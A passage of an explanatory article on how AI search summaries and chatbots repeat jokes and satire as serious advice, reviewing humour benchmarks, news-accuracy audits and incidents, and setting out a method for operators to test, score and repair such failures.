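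Reasoning step by step helped the larger models more. It lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by almost five points, but raised the scores of the largest Qwen model and GPT-4 Turbo by about three points each. However, ERNIE-Bot 4.0, the strongest Chinese model in the test, lost four points. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning has limited value here because these jokes depend more on a feel for language than on logic.

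Another of their tasks comes closer to testing whether a model notices a joke, because the model had to write its own reply. One question was whether nervous swimmers could leave their heads on the shore before getting into the water. GPT-4 Turbo missed the joke and recommended practising on the shore first. On average, replies still improved with scale. GPT-4, as judge, gave 5.4 out of 10 to the smallest Qwen model, 7.3 to the largest and 9.0 to GPT-4 Turbo. That last score is probably too high, since GPT-4 was judging a closely related model. On a sample of 50 questions, it gave GPT-4 Turbo 8.6, while people gave the equivalent of 7.1.

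All of these models are from 2023 or early 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But the absurd idea in this test comes from the user's question, which gives the model more warning than a joke reply to a sensible question would.

In *Drivel-ology*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested models on what they call "nonsense with depth". In one example, a person admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit so much that they buy all his merchandise. The collection has more than 1,200 such remarks in six languages. Models had to tell these remarks apart from ordinary sentences and pure nonsense and, in a separate task, choose the hidden meaning from a list. The table shows accuracy for three sizes of Qwen3.

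| Size | Choosing the meaning | Choosing the meaning, with "none of the above" added | Detection, English prompt | Detection, Mandarin prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 81.0% | 6.0% | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| 8 billion | 83.2% | 26.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% |
| 14 billion | 83.9% | 45.8% | 66.2% | 71.8% |

With "none of the above" added, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 45.8% with English prompts and from 2.4% to 47.9% with Mandarin ones, but this may have little to do with humour. Random guessing would score about 17% on this harder version. The smallest model did worse than that, probably because it preferred a plausible wrong answer to "none of the above". DeepSeek-V3, which did best on nearly everything else, scored only 15.5%. The larger Qwen3 models may mainly have been more willing to reject every option. That would still be useful, because a system that draws on a joke also has to be able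 to decide that none of its sources answers the question.

Detection did not improve steadily with model size in either language. Wang and colleagues could not afford to test the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.

### Sarcasm in larger and newer models

Gains are less consistent in studies of sarcasm. *Commander-GPT* (2025) tested models on posts that combine text and images, and the largest of its four models scored below one with 2.8 billion parameters. Complicated prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning also helped little.

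Reasoning also made RoLlama too likely to label sentences as satirical in the Romanian test. Smădu and colleagues compared its labels for 2,072 sentences with and without reasoning. Reasoning changed 330 correct "serious" labels to "satirical" and only 45 correct "satirical" labels to "serious". The affected sentences included personal experiences and reports of problems, which are common in sincere forum advice.

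*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' ratings of 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. It then measured how closely people and models agreed on which sentences were similar. For sarcastic sentences, the correlation with people was 0.59 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.71 for Gemma 4 31B. But across the Gemma models, the correlation for emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31.

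The researchers conclude that these patterns do not depend on model size, but their evidence is too weak to show this because the three Gemma models each came from a different generation and probably differed in training as well. A safer conclusion is that newer models did not become more human-like in every respect. The test also measures how closely a model's ratings match those of American students, not whether the model would follow a joke.

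Overall scores on hard reasoning tests are a poor guide to how well a model recognizes sarcasm. BIG-Bench Extra Hard has 23 tasks, including one on sarcasm. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* gives early scores of 9.8% to 44.8% for the best models and now lists Gemma 4 31B at 74.4%. These figures may not be directly comparable, because the early ones are harmonic averages, which a single weak task pulls down sharply. More importantly, most of the tasks test other skills, such as arithmetic, logic and tracking events over time, so a model could make most of that gain without getting better at recognizing sarcasm.

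### Which of the three abilities improves

Models have improved the most at recognising a joke when asked. The best evidence is the difference between small open models and GPT-5.6 on whole satirical articles, and gains on implied meaning and trick questions also support this. The improvement is much less certain for short texts with no context. For example, on the small set of checked Romanian sentences, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly below GPT-5, and neither was far above guessing.

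There is less evidence on whether models notice jokes unprompted. The FLUB replies suggest that larger models are better at noticing absurd questions, and a model that knows more about the world should also notice more absurd claims in its sources. But a plausible joke contains little that is absurd, and knowing more about the world helps less when the subject is invented, as with bixonimania.

Keeping a joke out of an answer is the ability least linked to model scale. When false sarcastic passages came first, Llama2-70B lost more accuracy than Llama2-7B, although it still answered more questions correctly. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from a document almost as often as the older GPT-3.5, while Claude Opus did so about half as often. Differences in post-training may matter more than size, because developers train models to answer from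 the documents they receive. That training reduces invented facts, but it could also make a model more likely to repeat a joke.

How a company builds its product also matters. Google's AI Mode, for example, labelled an SCP monster as fiction, but its AI Overviews did not. A company may also use a smaller, faster model for search summaries than for its best chatbot, and the chatbot's scores are then a poor guide to the quality of the summaries.

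A direct test would give a 2026 frontier model serious questions and retrieved pages containing unlabelled jokes, then count how often the jokes reached its answers. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, although AI companies may have run some privately. The Betoota study used current models but labelled the articles as satire. The Romanian study left its sentences unlabelled but asked whether each was satire. The experiments with sarcastic retrieved passages came closest to real use, but they used models from 2023 and 2024. An operator who upgrades to a newer model can reasonably expect it to reject absurd advice more often, but has no published error rate for how often it would still take jokes literally.

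## Testing a system before release and correcting it afterwards

An operator can measure that error rate on its own system. Outsiders can only ask the system questions and read its answers, but the operator also controls which pages the system finds, so it can present the same joke in several ways and check which versions the system repeats as serious advice.

### Building the test

Testers should run the test on the whole product, including its search tool, instructions and filters, because a fault in any of them can let a joke through. The questions should read like ordinary requests for help and give no hint that some of the sources are jokes. Testers should write new jokes, since models may have been trained on articles about the famous ones. They should also keep the joke pages in a private copy of the search collection, because other companies' systems might find pages on the open web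 and repeat them, as they did with bixonimania.

Testers can build several tests from one joke. For the smoke alarm joke, they would ask the system how to stop an alarm from chirping, and vary the material it can find from test to test.

| Version | What the system can find | What bad advice would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| All cues | The joke on its forum, with the forum's name and the replies | The system ignores even clear cues |
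| No cues | The text of the joke alone, at an address that reveals nothing | The system cannot recognise the joke from its wording |
| Copied | The same text on an electrician's website | The system trusts the site too much |
| Neutral | The same bad advice with the humour taken out | The system repeats bad advice of any kind |
| No joke | Only the other pages | The model learned the advice in training or made it up |

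The neutral version, which the experiments with sarcastic retrieved passages lacked, separates the effect of the humour from that of the wrong facts.

Each joke question should also be paired with a question whose serious answer sounds about as odd. For example, the best page on hiding a scratch on a wooden table might recommend rubbing it with a walnut, which is sincere and fairly common advice. The serious pages should appear on the same kinds of site as the jokes, because otherwise a system could pass by rejecting every forum.

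Full questions are better test inputs than keywords, because a tester who uses keywords might conclude that a system is safe when it has hardly answered anything. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches on Google in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 84.3% of the searches that began with "how", but for only 9.5% of those not phrased as questions.

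Testers should also ask each question more than once, because answers vary. If a system repeats a joke in one answer out of ten, asking once will miss it 90% of the time, while asking ten times will catch it about 65% of the time. In a broader test of chatbots, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. One of its five criteria was whether a model kept giving materially the same answer.

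### Two scores and a weight for harm

The results need at least two scores:

joke repetition rate = answers that pass on a joke as advice ÷ all answers to joke questions

serious rejection rate = answers that wrongly reject a serious source ÷ all answers to serious questions

Either score is easy to improve alone. A system that declines every question never repeats a joke, but it also rejects every serious source.

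Graders need a rule for borderline answers. They could reasonably count a joke as repeated if someone who read only the answer would learn the instruction but not that it was a joke. "Some users suggest removing the battery" would count, because it attributes the advice to users but gives no reason to doubt it. An answer that quotes the joke and explains that it is a joke would not count. Answers that say the source might be joking could go in a separate category.

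Testers should also record how often the search tool returned the joke. If it returned it for only 50 of 300 questions, a perfect score is evidence that the system handled 50 jokes well, while the other 250 results are evidence only about its search ranking, which may change.

Some failures are much worse than others, so a third figure can weight each one:

weight = severity × share of readers likely to follow the advice

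Suppose testers rate the severity of eating a daily rock at 60 out of 100 and guess that 1% of readers would do it. They rate disabling a smoke alarm at 100 and guess that 20% would do it. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives weights of 0.6 and 20, so one failure on the smoke alarm counts as much as about 33 failures on rocks. Because these inputs are guesses, a company could easily choose ones that improve its score, so it should publish the unweighted counts too. An average can also hide a single lethal answer, so any failure in the most severe group should delay the release until someone has found the cause.

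### How many questions are enough

A perfect score does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails on a share *p* of questions, the chance that it gets through *n* independent questions without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Questions with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a billion answers at that rate |
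|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 million |
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |

The true rate could be far lower than the limit, but the test gives no evidence of that. Even one failure in 300 questions raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The last column applies only if the test questions are a random sample of what users ask. A test made up of joke questions gives a failure rate for joke questions, which is more useful. Suppose a joke is the best match for one question in 10,000, and the system repeats 1% of those jokes. It would then repeat a joke in one answer per million, or 1,000 in a billion. To support a rate that low, a tester would need about three million answers without a failure if the questions were chosen at random, but only about 300 if they were all joke questions. The weakness of this estimate is that it depends on the figure of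 one in 10,000, which is made up for this example because nobody appears to have measured the real one.

The questions also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten jokes are closer to ten questions than to 300, because a system that misreads a joke once will probably misread it again when it is reworded. The checked Romanian sentences had this problem. A test report should give the number of different jokes as well as the number of answers.

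### Why odd questions escape testing

Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat before May 2024, so a test based on popular searches would not have included the question. Suppose people ask a particular odd question once in every 100 million searches. A random sample of a million past searches has only about a 1% chance of containing it. But if 100,000 different questions are each that rare, together they make up one search in every 1,000. A large search engine will therefore receive such questions constantly, even though its testers have seen almost none of them.

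Testing before release misses some questions because nobody has thought to ask them yet. People try strange things with a new feature, partly to see whether it will break, and they share the worst results. Some jokes are also written only after release. For example, nobody could have tested Grok in advance on the posts about Klay Thompson's missed shots, because people wrote them in response to a game that took place after Grok was released.

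Testers can get around part of this problem by collecting joke answers from forums and satirical articles, then having people write the questions that each one would seem to answer. This finds the rock question before a user asks it. The method still depends on what the testers think to look for, so an operator also needs to check a sample of real answers after release.

### An audit by 22 broadcasters

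*News Integrity in AI Assistants* is a good model for the grading. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published it with the BBC in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen to provoke mistakes. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own content where possible.

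The project teams had 271 journalists grade the answers, and hid which assistant had written each one. The journalists rated accuracy, sourcing and context, and checked whether the assistant had separated opinion from fact or added opinions of its own. For accuracy, a "significant" issue was one that could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. Staff at each broadcaster then rechecked every significant issue.

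Of 2,709 answers, 81% had an issue of some kind and 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, while only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with between 30% and 37% for the other three assistants. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters had added.

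The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. The EBU suggests that some of this variation comes from differences in how broadcasters applied the rating scale. Anyone who copies the method should have two graders rate the same sample of answers and report how often the graders agree.

Checking answers is also slow. Journalists reported that a single one could take several hours. At two hours each, 3,000 answers would take one person more than three years. A test with planted jokes avoids most of this work, because the graders know in advance what the bad advice looks like.

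### Gemini and the comedy segment

On 4 June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini replied that, according to Radio France, he allegedly had. It cited a satirical segment, "Charline Explodes the Facts", and repeated the presenter's lewd joke about Musk's right arm and her line that the gesture was "not a Nazi hello, no, no".

Gemini's reply had several other faults:

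- The link for the Radio France claim led to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, which contained none of the information in the answer.
- Gemini had altered the presenter's words. The closing "no, no" does not appear in Radio France's transcript.
- It supported another claim with a Wikipedia page but gave no link. That page credited "some media outlets" and pointed to an article behind a paywall.
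- It gave almost no context to help a reader understand the dispute.

The presenter's denial was sarcastic, and Gemini seems to have interpreted it that way, because it used the segment to support the claim that Musk did salute. The mistake was to treat a comedian's sarcasm as evidence at all. Gemini might therefore have scored full marks on a test that covered only what the presenter meant.

The prompt probably contributed, since it included an instruction to use Radio France's content. But Gemini could have followed that instruction without using comedy, and a user might reasonably ask for a trusted broadcaster's view. Radio France's evaluator objected that Gemini had spread false information in the broadcaster's name without mentioning that the source was humorous. The segment's title was the only hint of humour in the answer, and readers couldn't check it because the link was wrong.

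Perplexity made a less obvious mistake when Radio France asked why people hate Tesla. It based part of an otherwise factual answer on a satirical column without marking that part as satire. According to the answer, arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could now provoke hostility and even make the owner ashamed. A reader could easily believe this, whereas the joke about Musk's arm at least sounds odd in a news answer. Perplexity also used satire as a source in an answer for the Dutch broadcasters.

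The study counted satire errors under broader headings, such as sourcing or the difference between opinion and fact, so the 45% figure does not show how common they were. A later audit could count them separately by adding one question to the grading form about whether the answer relied on a source that was not meant literally.

### Accuracy audits of AI Overviews in 2026

The broadcasters left out AI Overviews because they often did not appear for current news questions. Two large audits in 2026 did cover them.

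*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of Google's AI Overviews that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. One AI model checked whether each AI Overview was correct, and another checked whether the cited passages supported every claim in it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3.

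Support from sources was much weaker. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 answers that Oumi could check fully, only 39% were both correct and fully supported. On 158 questions Oumi could compare across both models, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on Google's own corrected version, which answers the first objection but not the second. An error rate from deliberately difficult questions may not hold for everyday searches, which matters for estimates such as the one in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026). Oumi sells tools for building models like the one used to judge the sources,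 so it benefits from attention to the problem.

Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which are closer to real use, although about half of them concerned sport. AI Overviews appeared for 7,583 of the searches, and a language model split the answers into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the cited pages. It found 11.0% of the claims unsupported:

- For 7.0%, the cited pages did not address the claim.
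- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with one another.

Oumi found that about a third of claims were unsupported, a much higher share than Xu and colleagues found. It used harder questions and compared each answer only with the short passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the pages. Oumi's audit would therefore have missed support that appeared elsewhere on a page.

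We can learn little about jokes from either audit, because the advice to eat a rock every day would have passed a check of whether the cited source supports the answer. Oumi also checked answers against known facts, but questions with agreed factual answers are the opposite of data voids. Xu and colleagues left out Reddit, Facebook and other social media because their pages are hard to collect automatically, so their comparison would have missed the original glue comment. Facebook and Instagram alone supplied about 7% of the citations in their sample.

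They also found that nearly 30% of the sites that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. A tester who tries to trace a joke using only the ordinary results will miss many of the system's sources.

A company's chatbot and its search summaries also need separate tests. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. Popular chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign governments. AI summaries in search results did less well but still rejected most of them.

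### Full Fact's tests before and after its fact checks

Full Fact published a different kind of test in August 2026. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each false claim they were checking, and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some errors involved several models.

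Five of the six later errors had persisted. Two Gemini models, for instance, still described an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission. The sixth was new. After the fact check, Grok corrected a quotation it had invented from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

In other cases the fact check clearly helped. Every model that had identified a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real gave the right answer afterwards, and some models cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected other claims. Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so the error rate cannot be calculated, and the drop from 33 errors to six is only a rough sign of improvement.

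The companies had reasonable objections. Full Fact reached the models through a service for software developers, which may behave differently from the public apps, and two of the Gemini models were from an older generation. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts and not the images themselves. Google said that when it tried the same claims on its public website, the answers consistently debunked them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when the fact checks were already online, so the test cannot show how the website would have answered on the first day.

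Most of the false claims involved fake or wrongly captioned images, not jokes. A few involved fiction without the cues that would identify it as fiction, such as a video game clip and a scene from an Egyptian television series that ChatGPT took for real footage. The method would suit satire well. Testers could ask about a new satirical story on the day it appears, then again after its author or a fact-checker has explained it. If the answer improves only the second time, the system probably relied on the explanation to identify the joke.

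### Repairing more than one answer

When a bad answer gets through, the quickest repair is to block the search that produced it. This is a sensible first step when the advice is dangerous, but any other wording of the question can still produce the same advice, as the second glue answer showed. Broader repairs stop more jokes but also remove more good advice.

| Repair after the glue answer | What else it would stop | What it could remove by mistake |
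|---|---|---|
| Block the search "cheese not sticking to pizza" | Nothing | Good answers to that search |
| Block the Reddit thread | The same joke in answers to other questions, unless someone has copied it | The sensible reply at the top of the thread |
| Require a second, independent source for advice from a forum | Most jokes that one person made once | A boiler repair that only one person has described |
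| Reject answers that tell people to swallow something that isn't food | Glue, rocks and similar jokes that nobody has written yet | Advice on edible glue for decorating cakes, if the rule is crude |

The last repair does not depend on identifying the joke, but it covers only one kind of danger and would do nothing about the smoke alarm. An operator will usually need both a quick block on the page and a broader rule that takes longer to test.

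Testers can check whether a repair works on the whole class of questions by writing new wordings and new jokes of the same type and withholding half of them from the engineers who make the repair. If the system passes only the half that the engineers saw, the repair does not extend to the rest of the class. Testers should also rerun the serious questions, because a repair that lowers the joke repetition rate from 2% to 1% but raises the serious rejection rate from 5% to 20% may leave users worse off.

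The operator then has to watch what people write about the mistake. Full Fact's results show that an article about a false claim can correct a system, while the news stories about glue helped bring back the bad advice. The outcome depends on whether the system keeps the correction with the claim. Testers can check this by adding news reports and fact checks to the private collection and asking questions that assume the joke is true, such as how long to leave a smoke alarm without its battery. They should repeat these questions after each change to the model or the search index, and for some weeks after any burst of publicity.

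Journalists can help by putting the correction in the same sentence as the bad advice. A retrieval system that splits the article into passages is then less likely to separate the two.

### Reporting the incident

A public report lets other operators test their own systems for the same fault. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD keeps a similar register. Both list Grok's story about Klay Thompson, but neither explanation accounts for the joke text that may have been its real source. A fuller report would make such a case easier to settle. It should include:

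- the exact question, the date, the language and the product
- the whole answer, with its links, and not only the funny part
- a saved copy of the source page, since its owner may change or delete it
- the cue that would have warned a reader, and where the system lost it
- any harm that followed, or a statement that nobody has looked for any

An operator can add information that outsiders lack, such as which passages the model received and how many users saw the answer. If the advice was dangerous, these records could also help it warn those users. Companies may hesitate to publish details that could help someone sue them, and that risk is real. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports a ruling against Google. An operator could still share the question, the source and the fix without releasing anything about its users.

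Plausible jokes deserve a report even when nobody was hurt and the answer wasn't funny, because news outlets are unlikely to notice them.
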